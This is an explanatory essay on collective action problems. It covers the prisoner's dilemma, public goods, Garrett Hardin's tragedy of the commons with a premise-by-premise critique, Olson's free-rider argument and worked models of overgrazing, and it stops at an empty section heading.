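# Hardin's Collective Action Problem and Why Cooperation Fails When Everyone Would Gain

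## What a collective action problem is

A collective action problem arises when the members of a group would all gain by acting together, but each has reason to do something else. Flatmates face one when the kitchen is dirty, and fishing fleets face one when cod stocks are shrinking. An evenly split restaurant bill is a good first example because the arithmetic is easy.

Suppose six people eat together and agree to split the bill equally. A dish priced at 12 shekels now costs the person who orders it 2, since the other five pay the remaining 10. It therefore makes sense to order a dish even if you value it at only 3 or 4 shekels. When all six reason this way, each pays for a lot of food he would not have bought at full price. Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe (2004), in *The Inefficiency of Splitting the Bill*, tested this with students at a restaurant near the Technion in Israel. Students who paid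 for their own meals ordered food costing 37.3 shekels on average, while those who split the bill averaged 50.9. Before telling the diners how they would pay, the researchers asked 24 of them which arrangement they preferred, and 19 wanted to pay separately.

Appetites differ, and at a real table the biggest eater may come out ahead. It is easier to see how everyone can lose when everyone has the same figures, as in the same researchers' laboratory version of the dinner. Six people each choose how many units of something to take, and they split the total cost equally. A unit costs 10. Three units are worth 44 to the person who takes them, and five are worth 50. If everyone takes three, each pays 30 and gains 14. If one person then moves up to five, he gets 6 more in value while his share of the bill rises by only 3.33, so he gains 16.67 and the other five gain 10.67 each. He stops at five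 because a sixth unit would bring him 1 and cost him 1.67. The value and cost to him of each extra unit are the same whatever the other five take. So all six take five units, and each pays 50 for something worth 50, when they could each have gained 14 by taking three.

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but individual interests or expectations tend to lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone. To *cooperate* is to do one's part in what would benefit the group, and to *defect* is to withhold it, whether or not one promised to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives a similar definition, with two useful details. First, the bad outcome need only be a risk, so flatmates who keep their kitchen clean still had a collective action problem, which they solved. Second, what matters is how people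 see their own interests, so a group can fail because its members wrongly believe that doing their part would leave them worse off.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a collective action problem in the smallest group, two people, is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each suspect freedom in return for testimony against the other. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both keep silent, both serve token sentences on a lesser charge. For the suspects, cooperating means keeping silent.

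The table below replaces the sentences with numbers, where higher is better. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both cooperate, each gets 3, the "reward" R. If only Ann defects, she gets 5, the "temptation" T, and Ben gets 0, the "sucker's payoff" S. If only Ben defects, he gets 5 and she gets 0. If both defect, each gets 1, the "punishment" P. Any game with these four outcomes is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S.

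Ann does not know what Ben will do. If he cooperates, she gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, which makes it her *dominant strategy*, a choice that is better for a player whatever the others do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only her own payoffs, so Ann can reason this way without knowing Ben's character, plans or payoffs. Ben reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

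A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. From mutual cooperation, either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player can move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. From mutual defection, a player who switches to cooperation falls from 1 to 0. Mutual defection also has the lowest combined payoff of the four outcomes, 2 compared with 5 or 6 for the others. Ann and Ben can't improve on cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other, since 5 and 0 average 2.5, less than the 3 each gets from cooperating.

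Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, explains why talking beforehand and agreeing to cooperate does not help self-interested players. Each still has to decide whether to keep the agreement, and the payoffs are the same as before. Breaking it yields 5 rather than 3 if the other player keeps his word, and 1 rather than 0 if he doesn't. Something other than these payoffs would have to make the agreement binding.

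People who each play their dominant strategy can still reach a good outcome. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Social interactions*, a textbook chapter, describes a game in which two farmers, Anil and Bala, must each plant either rice or cassava. Anil's land suits cassava and Bala's suits rice, and prices fall if both bring the same crop to market. Cassava is Anil's dominant strategy (4 against 1 if Bala grows rice, 3 against 2 if he grows cassava), and rice is Bala's. When each plants his dominant crop, both get 4, the best result available to either. In the prisoner's dilemma, the problem arises because two conditions hold together: defecting is better for each person whatever the others do, and universal defection is worse for each than universal cooperation. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defines a "social dilemma" for a group of any size by these two conditions, and the dinner for six meets both.

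### Goods to produce and goods to preserve

The benefit a group fails to provide is very often a *public good*, meaning that nobody in the group can be kept from enjoying it and one person's use does not reduce it. For example, a householder who pays for a street lamp cannot stop his neighbours from walking home by its light, and their use leaves no less light for him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates the link to the prisoner's dilemma with a two-person case. Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a local radio station, which both can hear once it is on the air. Setting it up costs 150, less than the 200 it is worth to them together. If they split the cost, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays for it all, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, there is no station and neither gains or loses anything. These payoffs are T, R, P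 and S again, with values of 100, 25, 0 and −50, so neither pays.

A *common-pool resource* resembles a public good only in that users are hard to exclude, since each unit one user takes is lost to the others. Fish in the sea are the usual example, and the famous one is the biologist Garrett Hardin's pasture, on which any herdsman may graze as many animals as he likes. Hardin's pasture is also under *open access*, meaning that anyone may use it without limit. A pasture that a village owns and regulates is still a common-pool resource, but it is not open-access.

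Any of these labels can change over time. Radio broadcasts were a public good when anyone with a receiver could tune in, but stopped being one when broadcasters could exclude people who had not paid. Landowners can easily keep people off their land mainly because courts will back them; a fence alone stops few determined trespassers. Whether a good is public therefore depends on technology and law as well as on its physical nature.

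Sometimes cooperating means *contributing*, giving up money or effort to make something that would not otherwise exist, such as the radio station. Sometimes it means *restraint*, passing up something one could have taken or done. Dawes describes pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, when the city asked residents to walk or cycle. One car makes no noticeable difference to the air, so each resident is better off driving, and cyclists breathe the drivers' exhaust. Public goods and common-pool resources can each require either kind of cooperation. Clean air, for example, is a public good that people preserve by restraint. Farmers who share an irrigation system, another of CORE Econ's examples, must both help maintain the canals and limit how much water they use.

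Restraint has an added drawback when people share a common-pool resource, because others can take what one user leaves. Sally's listening takes nothing from the radio station that Bob paid for, but if one crew spares a whale, the next crew can kill it. Taylor recounts how whalers in the 1950s and 1960s knowingly killed far more blue and fin-back whales each year than the survivors could replace. Seventeen countries had set up a commission to regulate the catch, but it could not enforce its limits, and members did not always observe them. Profits fell as whales grew scarce, and by 1968 only Japan and the Soviet Union were still whaling.

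### Coordination problems and zero-sum conflicts

In a pure coordination problem, people lack only information, which the whalers had. For example, two friends agree to meet at the cathedral, but one goes to St Patrick's and the other to St Brendan's. Neither gains from the other's mistake, and a phone call would fix it. Similarly, if everybody else drives on the right, a driver who cares only about his own safety will too, so neither public spirit nor police are needed. One way to tell the two kinds of problem apart is to ask whether the problem would remain if everyone knew for certain what the others were going to do. The friends would meet, but Ann would still do better by defecting even if she knew that Ben would cooperate.

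Some cases fall between the two, and writers disagree about where to draw the line. Taylor reports a strong definition by the philosopher Jon Elster that counts only prisoner's dilemmas as collective action problems. Taylor's own definition is wider and covers any case in which rational individual action can lead to an outcome that everyone ranks below another available one. It includes the game of chicken, in which each player would rather give way than have nobody give way. Taylor excludes the stag hunt, which he calls an assurance game. In a stag hunt each player is glad to cooperate if the other does, and Taylor argues that rational players will therefore settle on the outcome they all like best. He seems too confident about this. A player who doubts the other's intentions has good reason to defect, and two players who doubt each other end up with an outcome that both regret, as Ann and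 Ben do. Elster, too, was willing to treat such cases as collective action problems, though less serious ones. The definition above mentions expectations as well as interests so that it includes them.

Zero-sum conflicts also differ from collective action problems. When two people divide a fixed sum of money, whatever one gains, the other loses. No division is better for both than any other, so they cannot fail as a group in the way that the diners did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff depends on the players' choices, which makes it possible for both to end up worse off than they could have been.

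A conflict can fall outside the definition without being strictly zero-sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses climate change as an example. It is a collective action problem for nations, which last for centuries, because all of them will eventually be worse off than if all had cut their emissions. It may not be one for individual people. Those who are now old and rich will mostly die before the worst harm arrives, and that harm will fall mainly on people who are younger, poorer or not yet born. The old and rich would gain nothing if everyone cut emissions, so not everyone would be better off. The entry concludes that the problem at this level is worse than a collective action problem.

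### Two obstacles, and what "rational" means

Ann had two reasons to defect, one for each choice Ben might make. The first is *free riding*, which means enjoying a benefit that others produce or preserve without doing one's own part. If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. The second is *fear of exploitation*, which is reluctance to cooperate because others may defect and leave the cooperator with the worst outcome. If Ben defects, Ann gets 0 by cooperating instead of 1 by defecting.

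Calling her choice rational means only that it serves her own payoff, which is whatever she is after and need not be selfish. Parents at a parade, for example, may lift their children onto their shoulders purely for the children's sake. Each child sees better if its own parent lifts it, whatever the other parents do. But once every parent has done so, the children see about as well as they did from the ground, and all the parents have sore backs. A rational choice also need not be wise. The diner who adds a third course because he pays only a sixth of the menu price is rational in this sense, even if the extra food is bad for his health.

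Dawes separates outward payoffs, such as money or comfort, from what people value, and observes that many people would not rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it. A situation that is a prisoner's dilemma in money may therefore not be one once conscience is counted. Gneezy and colleagues found signs of this in the laboratory. Students who split the cost six ways would have earned the most individually by taking five units, but they took 3.42 on average, hardly more than the 3.17 taken by students who bore their own costs. A further group paid a sixth of their own costs, and nobody paid the rest. These students had the same private incentive as those who split the cost, but taking more harmed no one else, and they took 4.67.

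The result in the restaurant was different. There, too, the researchers charged some diners a sixth of their own order and paid the rest. These diners ordered 57.4 shekels of food on average, against 50.9 at the tables that split the bill, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 12 of these diners, the researchers could have missed a modest amount of consideration for others. Still, the diners showed little sign of it, although they came from the same student population that held back in the laboratory. The researchers suspect that some people cooperate because an unfamiliar task confuses them, and that volunteers in a laboratory may sense that someone is testing their fairness.

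## Hardin's argument, premise by premise

Garrett Hardin (1915–2003) was an American biologist who taught human ecology at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He is easy to confuse with Russell Hardin, a political scientist who also wrote about collective action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the biologist as "G. Hardin". Garrett Hardin wrote *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) to argue that people must give up the freedom to have as many children as they like. Some readers know just the essay's pasture example, which takes up only a few paragraphs.

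The essay opens with the nuclear arms race. Two experts, J. B. Wiesner and H. F. York, had concluded that the great powers were losing security even as their military power grew, and that science and technology offered no way out. Hardin calls this a "no technical solution" problem. He defines a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and requires little or no change in people's values or morals. He puts population in the same class. Better wheat or farms in the sea would feed more people for a while, but a finite world can support only a finite number, so growth has to stop eventually.

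Hardin argues that parents cannot be relied on to stop of their own accord at about the right number of children. He blames the hope that they will on Adam Smith's "invisible hand", or at least on the popular version of it, in which decisions that people make separately turn out best for society as a whole. His counterexample is the pasture, which he took from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist whose *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* (1833) compared a private field with a common. Lloyd observed that a farmer who puts more cattle into his own fully stocked field gains nothing, because they eat what his other cattle would have eaten. On a common, they mostly eat grass that other people's cattle would have had. In *Ethical Implications of Carrying Capacity* (1977), Hardin found passing references to the idea as far back as Aristotle, and he also credited work that H. Scott Gordon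 had published in 1954.

### The pasture and its arithmetic

Hardin asks the reader to imagine a pasture open to all. War, poaching and disease may keep the herds small for centuries, but once life becomes settled the pasture fills up. Each herdsman then asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. He would keep all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. The animal would also add to overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so his part is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and then another. The others do the same, and together they ruin the pasture.

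The argument has six premises, though Hardin does not list them:

- Anyone may use the pasture (open access).
- The pasture is finite.
- The owner of an animal keeps everything it earns.
- All the herders share the damage it does.
- Each herder does whatever brings him the most.
- No binding rule limits the herds.

Suppose an extra animal brings its owner 1 and does damage *d* in total, which *n* herders share equally. The owner bears only *d/n* of the damage, so he gains overall if *d* is less than *n*. The group as a whole loses if *d* is more than 1. Whenever *d* lies between 1 and *n*, each herder has reason to add an animal even though it makes the group poorer. The table gives some examples for ten herders.

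| Damage *d* from one extra animal | Change for its owner | Change for the other nine together | Change for the group | Change for each herder if all ten add one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.95 | −0.45 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.7 | −2.7 | −2 | −2 |
| 12 | −0.2 | −10.8 | −11 | −11 |

With Hardin's own figures, +1 and a fraction of −1, *d* is 1. A herder who adds an animal then gains 0.9 at his neighbours' expense, and if all ten add one, each ends up where he started. The outcome is a tragedy only if *d* is above 1, which is plausible on a crowded pasture, where overgrazing lets in weeds and erosion. If *d* is 3, the herders are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by adding an animal whatever the others do, but when all of them add one, each loses 2.

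Hardin also goes too far when he writes that each man must increase his herd "without limit". Damage per animal rises as the pasture fills, and once it passes *n* even a selfish herder stops. With ten herders and damage of 12, for example, he would lose 0.2 by adding an animal. Lloyd recognized this in 1833, writing that a common has a "point of saturation" just as an enclosed field does, but at a different position. A sole owner would stop when the next animal did as much damage as it was worth, while ten herders would stop only when it did ten times that much damage. The argument therefore establishes overgrazing, but not whether the grass survives. Some might survive with ten herders, but with a thousand it could all be gone long before any of them had a selfish reason to stop.

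### What each premise contributes

If one person owns the pasture, *n* is 1 and he adds an animal only when *d* is below 1. His interest is then the same as the group's, because he is its only member. The argument therefore works only if the damage is shared.

The private gain matters just as much, though it is easier to overlook. If the ten herders owned the cattle jointly as well as the grass, each would receive a tenth of what an extra animal earned and bear a tenth of the damage. Each would then want another animal only if *d* was below 1, which is also when the group would gain from one. Cole, Epstein and McGinnis (2014), in *Digging Deeper into Hardin's Pasture*, similarly argue that the tragedy requires not only open access but also private ownership of the cattle, grass that users can take for themselves, and institutions that enforce property and contracts so that people can trade.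 Trade probably matters because a herder who cannot sell his cattle has little use for more than his family can eat or milk.

The pasture is finite, so the damage from an extra animal eventually becomes serious. Hardin concludes from this that whether an act is right depends on the state of the system at the time. A plainsman of the early nineteenth century could kill a bison, cut out the tongue for his dinner and leave the rest, and Hardin does not think him wasteful in any important sense. The same act would be appalling with only a few thousand bison left. Hardin's grandfather used to say that flowing water purifies itself every ten miles, which was nearly true when few people lived along the rivers.

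Overgrazing can happen without open access. Ten families with exclusive rights to a pasture, and no limit on their herds, would overgraze it for the same reason that ten strangers would. Open access makes the problem worse by letting newcomers in. As the number of herders *n* rises, each bears a smaller share of the damage, and the point at which selfish herders stop adding animals moves further out. Even if the ten families agree to limit their herds, an eleventh can arrive and graze its animals on the grass they spared.

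Hardin's premise that each herder simply maximises his own gain is open to doubt, since the students who split a bill in Gneezy and colleagues' laboratory held back when taking more would have cost the others money. A fairly small amount of concern for others can be enough to stop a herder from adding an animal. When *d* is 3, the owner of an extra animal gains 0.7 and his nine neighbours lose 2.7 between them, so he will leave it at home if he counts a loss to a neighbour as 26% as serious as a loss to himself. With the same concern, he would still add the animal if *d* were 2, so modest concern limits the overgrazing without ending it.

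The premise most open to doubt is that no binding rule limits the herds. Hardin writes as if this followed from sharing the pasture, but people who share a pasture can also regulate it. Scientific American's *The Tragedy of the Tragedy of the Commons*, an opinion piece, cites Susan Cox's finding that local institutions regulated early pastures well. Herders who can see the grass failing have an obvious reason to make a rule. Hardin's own remedy, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", is possible only if people caught in a commons can sometimes make one, so his pasture is best read as an account of what happens if they don't.

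Hardin's model also explains little about why the herders might fail to make a rule. They are all alike, and none is powerful enough to stop the others from making one. The same opinion piece argues that climate change is not a tragedy of the commons, because companies that profit from fossil fuels blocked the policies that would have reduced emissions. This is a fair criticism of what the model leaves out. But a company that fights a limit on emissions is still protecting its own gain from an activity that mostly harms others, so the herder's reasoning may explain why it fights the limit.

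### From cattle to children

Hardin applies the pasture to population by putting children in the place of cattle. If every family had to live on its own resources, he argues, parents who had more children than they could feed would lose some of them, and the public would have no reason to care about family size. He cites David Lack's finding that something like this limits the number of chicks that birds raise. In a welfare state, everybody shares the cost of a child, as everybody who uses the pasture shares the damage from a cow. In late 1967, some thirty members of the United Nations had declared that the size of a family was for the family alone to decide. Hardin rejected this and concluded that freedom to breed would "bring ruin to all". He compares compulsion to taxes and parking meters but does not say what form limits on births would take.

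People decide how many children to have for more reasons than Hardin's argument allows. CU Boulder's *The tragedy of the 'Tragedy of the Commons'* (2019) describes a paper in which Lori Mae Hunter, a sociologist, and Aseem Prakash, a political scientist, make this case. In Nepal, where resources are scarce, women tend to want more children, who can help gather firewood and animal feed. In Rwanda, the number of children per woman fell from 6.1 to 4.6, without any cut in welfare, after the government made family planning a priority and the mass media changed men's attitudes to birth control. Population is also a poor guide to environmental damage. Americans emit 16.49 tons of carbon dioxide per head and Tanzanians about 0.22, a 75-fold difference.

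Others object to the politics behind the argument. *Garrett Hardin*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American organisation that tracks extremist groups, describes him as a white nationalist. He sat on the board of the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which campaigns against immigration, and accepted grants from the Pioneer Fund, which the profile describes as a promoter of racist pseudo-science. In a biology textbook he wrote that society seemed in little danger of losing anything valuable by sterilising "all feeble-minded individuals". In a 1997 interview he called a multiethnic society "insanity".

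Some of this shows in the 1968 essay. Hardin writes, as a "genetically trained biologist", that in a just system people who were biologically fitter to look after property would inherit more of it. Levine, in *Garret Hardin and the extreme right*, replies that biology cannot show who deserves property. But some critics read the essay carelessly. The SPLC profile says Hardin accused "certain racial groups" of overbreeding to increase their power, when he was asking how a welfare state should deal with any family, religion, race or class that did so. The opinion piece in Scientific American says he dwelt on the benefits "if children of improvident parents starve to death", but the starving children are part of his hypothetical world without public support. These corrections do little to defend Hardin himself, given his later statements about race and immigration.

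The pasture argument is about cattle and grass, and whether its conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on Hardin's politics. Scientific American accepts that his white nationalism "should not automatically condemn" the merits of the idea, but attacks it on historical grounds. Levine, though suspicious of Hardin, calls the problem "pervasive and profound". The economists Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello judge that the essay "remains important despite some historical and conceptual flaws". Accepting the pasture argument also does not commit anyone to compulsory limits on births. That would require parents to respond to shared burdens much as herders do, and the evidence from Nepal and Rwanda suggests that their decisions are more complicated.

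### Free riding and fear in Hardin's text

Hardin never uses the term "free rider", but the idea is implicit in the herder's calculation. If the other nine hold back, the tenth can enjoy the grass they have spared and still sell his extra cow. If nobody holds back, nobody is free riding, because there is no restraint to take advantage of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts the tragedy of the commons as a free rider problem, since the incentive not to do one's part endangers the resource. Hardin comes closest to the term when he defends compulsory taxes on the grounds that voluntary ones "would favor the conscienceless".

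People who retell the story often add a motive that Hardin's calculation leaves out. In the opinion piece in Scientific American, the herders worry that their neighbours' cattle will eat the best grass, so they send out more of their own to eat it first. In the magazine Distillations, each herdsman adds cattle knowing that others will do the same. In Hardin's 1968 essay, the herdsman asks only what one more animal is worth to him. He doesn't need to guess what the others will do, because when *d* is 3 the animal leaves him 0.7 better off either way.

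Fear of exploitation comes in later, when Hardin discusses appeals to conscience. Suppose we ask a man who is exploiting a commons to stop for the common good. According to Hardin, he receives two messages. The one we intend is that we will openly condemn him as a bad citizen if he refuses. But he also senses that we will secretly think him a "simpleton" if he agrees, someone we can shame into standing aside while the rest of us carry on. Hardin calls this a "double bind", a term he takes from Gregory Bateson, who thought that such contradictory messages helped to cause schizophrenia. Hardin claims that the double bind always endangers a person's mental health, but he gives no evidence that appeals to conscience have this effect. The man's suspicion is reasonable even if they don't, because he loses 2.7 if he holds back while nine others each add an animal, and 2 if he joins them.

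Hardin is more direct in *Living on a lifeboat* (1974), an essay against food aid and open immigration. He compares a rich country to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for ten more, while a hundred others swim around it. He recommends admitting none of them, to keep a margin of safety. In a passage on the commons, he says it is useless to ask independent herdsmen to act responsibly, "for they dare not". The considerate herdsman "suffers more than a selfish one". The herdsmen's motive here is fear of exploitation, though Hardin does not separate it from free riding.

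He adds that "one less than everyone" is enough to ruin a system of voluntary restraint. The arithmetic alone does not support this. If nine herders hold back and the tenth adds one animal, each of the nine loses 0.3, which is not ruinous. One man could ruin the pasture only if he kept adding cattle until he had a very large herd, or if the others stopped holding back once they saw him profiting from their restraint. Hardin does not say which he has in mind. The second seems more likely, and it depends on how people react to a cheat as well as on what they stand to gain.

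### Do appeals to conscience eliminate conscience?

Hardin also makes an evolutionary argument against relying on conscience, which he takes from Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of Charles Darwin. When people are asked to have fewer children, those who ignore the plea have more children than those who respond to it. If children take after their parents in this respect, the people who respond make up a smaller share of each generation and eventually disappear.

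The arithmetic is sound if all of this is true. Suppose half the couples in a population respond to the plea and have two children each, the other half have three, and every child grows up to marry and behave as its parents did. The share who respond falls from 50% to 40% in one generation and 31% in two. After ten generations it is below 2%.

Hardin's argument depends heavily on how closely children resemble their parents. He says it makes no difference whether they acquire a conscience through genes or upbringing, and asks what the point of education would be if they could acquire it through neither. But education weakens his argument, because teachers can reach other people's children too. Suppose a fifth of the children in both responsive and unresponsive families turn out unlike their parents. The responsive then settle at about 37% of the population. The figure would be higher if schools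 and public campaigns won over more children from unresponsive families than they lost from responsive ones.

Family size is also a doubtful measure of conscience. A Rwandan couple who use contraception because they want a smaller family are not sacrificing anything for the common good. If people like them have fewer children, we can't infer from it whether conscience is dying out. Hardin offers no evidence from any population that it is. Charles Galton Darwin himself thought the change might take hundreds of generations, which at 25 years each is at least 5,000 years. A change that slow is a weak reason not to appeal to conscience now.

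Hardin claims that the argument applies equally to any commons, but it is even weaker when the restraint doesn't involve having children. Having fewer children directly reduces a person's share of the next generation, while keeping fewer cows only makes a herder poorer. Natural selection would work against him only if poorer herders left fewer descendants. Hardin's own figures for nations in the lifeboat essay show the opposite pattern, with populations doubling every 87 years in rich countries and every 35 in poor ones.

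The lifeboat essay also contains a version of this argument that does not depend on heredity. A passenger who feels guilty about his good luck gives up his seat to a swimmer. The swimmer feels no guilt, or he would not climb aboard, so the boat now has one fewer person with a conscience. Something similar could happen on the pasture if considerate herders went out of business first and sold their cattle to less considerate ones. This could remove conscience from the people who use the pasture, though not from the human race, and it might take only a few bad years.

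## Free riding and how much it costs the group

Suppose a village wants a sea wall and asks every household for money. A householder can reason that if the others pay for the wall, it will protect his house whether or not he paid, and if they don't, his own contribution won't buy one. Either way he does better by keeping his money. If most of his neighbours reason as he does, there will be no wall, although every household would rather have paid its share and had one.

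According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, free riding is most likely to cause trouble under three conditions: each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, each would probably lose more by contributing than they would gain, and each person's decision has little effect on what others decide. Sometimes the group then produces nothing. In other cases some members contribute and the rest benefit without contributing, so a village building a wall, for example, ends up with a lower one than it wanted.

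John Stuart Mill used this reasoning in 1848 to defend a legal limit on working hours. Suppose all workers would be better off with a nine-hour day than a ten-hour one, but each would gain by working the tenth hour if most of the others stopped at nine. Then they can get the shorter day only if the law forbids the longer one.

### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people will not act on their common interest unless the group is small, or something forces or rewards its members individually. He argued that this is true even if everyone in the group is rational and they all agree about what they want. Until the 1960s, many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it.

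Olson began with competitive markets. Wheat farmers all want a high price for wheat, and together they could raise it by growing less. But one farmer's crop is too small to affect the price, so if he cuts back alone, he just has less to sell. Farmers who want the government to support the price face the same problem. One farmer's dues make no noticeable difference to a lobby, and if it succeeds, he will get the higher price whether or not he paid. Olson's most persuasive example is taxation. Governments can appeal to patriotism, and everyone needs law and order, yet no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

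Olson thought small groups were different. Suppose the sea wall costs 100 and prevents 300 in damage. If two people own equal shares of the land behind it, each saves 150, so either would build the wall even if he had to pay for all of it. Olson calls such a group "privileged". If there are five owners, each saves 60, and none of them will build it alone. But in a group of five, the others notice when one owner doesn't pay, and they may then refuse to pay too. An owner who foresees this may decide to pay his share of 20. Olson calls this an "intermediate" group and thinks theory cannot predict what it will do.

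With 300 owners, each would save 1, which is three times his share of the cost. Even so, nobody would notice if he kept his money, and he has no selfish reason to pay. Olson calls this group "latent" because it could act but won't without a "selective incentive", a reward for those who contribute or a penalty for those who don't.

Inequality can help get the wall built. If a hotel owns half the land, it saves 150 and will build the wall by itself, while everyone else pays nothing. Olson describes this as "exploitation" of the great by the small and suggests that it may explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of the cost of alliances such as NATO. The hotel's wall would still be too low, because the hotel will add another layer of stone only if that prevents more damage to its own property than the stone costs, and half the damage the layer prevents is to other people's property.

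### A public-goods game for four

Economists often study free riding with the linear public-goods game. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* used a version of this game in an experiment with 182 men from a German university. In groups of four, each player has 20 units of money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and share it equally among the four, whatever each put in. Each unit contributed therefore becomes 1.6 units, of which the contributor gets back 0.4.

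The table gives one player's final holding if everyone contributes either all 20 or nothing.

| Other players who contribute | He contributes | He keeps his 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Contributing leaves him 12 worse off in every row, because he gives up 20 and gets back 8, so keeping the money is his dominant strategy. But if all four keep it, each has 20 instead of the 32 they would each have if all four contributed. A lone free rider gets 44 and leaves the others with 24 each. A lone contributor ends up with 8, while the other three get 28 each.

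The group has 80 in total if nobody contributes, and each contributor adds 12, up to 128. One free rider therefore reduces the group's total by 12, since he gains 12 himself and the other three lose 8 each. If all four free ride, the group loses 48, three eighths of the 128 it could have had. The multiplier need not be 1.6, but *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* explains that it must lie between 1 and the number of players for the game to be a dilemma. Below 1, contributions would shrink the total. Above 4, a player would get back more than he put in, so even a selfish player would contribute everything.

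This is a prisoner's dilemma with four players. Like the dinner for six, it meets Dawes's two conditions for a social dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in all many-player prisoner's dilemmas, each player most prefers to be the only defector and least prefers to be the only cooperator.

Russell Hardin (1971), in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma*, showed that Olson's problem has the structure of an n-person prisoners' dilemma in both intermediate and latent groups. He concluded that the logic is the same in both, although intermediate groups may succeed more often as a statistical matter.

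Hardin also proved that cooperation would win if the players voted on how the game should end. In the four-player game, universal contribution beats universal free riding by four votes to none, because everyone prefers 32 to 20. It beats the outcome with one free rider by three votes to one. It would only tie with the outcome in which two players contribute and two don't, since the free riders would get 36 each. But Hardin's theorem covers only "realizable" outcomes, and this one is hard to realize because the two contributors would get 16 each when they could have kept 20.

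People who vote for a tax that none of them would pay voluntarily are therefore not being inconsistent. When the choice is between taxing everyone and taxing no one, no voter can be the only person who doesn't pay.

Three players can also gain by contributing even if the fourth never does, since they get 24 each. Russell Hardin discusses such subgroups in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding. The three have a collective action problem of their own, because each could get 36 by dropping out alone. They may resent the fourth player, but if they all withhold their contributions to punish him, they hurt themselves too.

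### How much overgrazing costs

In the linear game, every contribution does the same amount of good. Modeling a pasture requires a different game, because an extra animal does more damage when the pasture is crowded. Suppose each animal is worth 120 − *G* when *G* animals are grazing. A lone animal is worth 119, but when 120 animals are grazing, each is worth nothing.

All *G* animals together are worth *G*(120 − *G*). This total is highest when *G* is 60, at 3,600. With 59 or 61 animals, it would be 3,599.

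Now let *n* herders choose their herds separately. A herder with *g* animals, whose neighbours have *H* between them, earns *g*(120 − *g* − *H*). Another animal brings him 120 − *G*, the going value, but it also takes about 1 off the value of each of the *g* animals he already has. It takes just as much off each of his neighbours' animals, which he ignores. He keeps adding animals until the gain and his own loss are equal, so that

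*g* = 120 − *G*.

The right-hand side is the same for every herder, so they all have herds of the same size, and *G* = *ng*. Substituting this gives *g* = 120 − *ng*, and therefore

*g* = 120/(*n* + 1) and *G* = 120*n*/(*n* + 1).

This is the Nash equilibrium. Each animal is worth 120/(*n* + 1), and the group earns 14,400*n*/(*n* + 1)². The most the group could earn is 3,600, so the share it keeps is 4*n*/(*n* + 1)².

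| Herders | Animals per herder | Animals in all | Value of each animal | Group's earnings | Share of the best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 100% |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 89% |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 56% |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 1,100 | 31% |
| 119 | 1 | 119 | 1 | 119 | 3% |

Two herders lose little from free riding, because each owns half the animals that are harmed when he adds more. Five herders earn 400 each when they free ride, but would earn 720 each if they kept 12 animals apiece. Each would be tempted to break an agreement to keep 12, because if he went up to 20 while the others stayed at 12, he would earn 1,040 and they would earn 624 each.

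If the five herders could choose only between 12 and 20 animals, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, with 20 as the dominant strategy. When they can keep any number, no herd size is dominant. A herder does best with 36 animals if his four neighbours have 12 each, but with 20 if they have 20 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the tragedy of the commons as a kind of many-player prisoner's dilemma. That description fits Garrett Hardin's herdsman, who decides whether to add one more animal, better than it fits this game.

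Selfish herders stop adding animals at some point, as they do on Garrett Hardin's pasture, and here even 119 herders stop at 119 animals in total. The pasture also survives, because an animal's value depends only on how many are grazing now. If the herders sold half their animals tomorrow, the rest would immediately be worth as much as if the overgrazing had never happened. Overgrazing can therefore be severely wasteful for the group, but it does not ruin them.

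The French economist Augustin Cournot used the same algebra in 1838 for firms that sell the same product, with output in place of animals and price in place of an animal's value. Olson recognised Cournot's theory as a special case of his own. A firm restricts its output only as long as its share of the gain from a higher price covers what the restriction costs it. When firms fail to hold back, their customers get lower prices, so free riding among sellers can be good for everyone else, whereas overgrazing benefits no such outside group.

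### What it takes to ruin a commons

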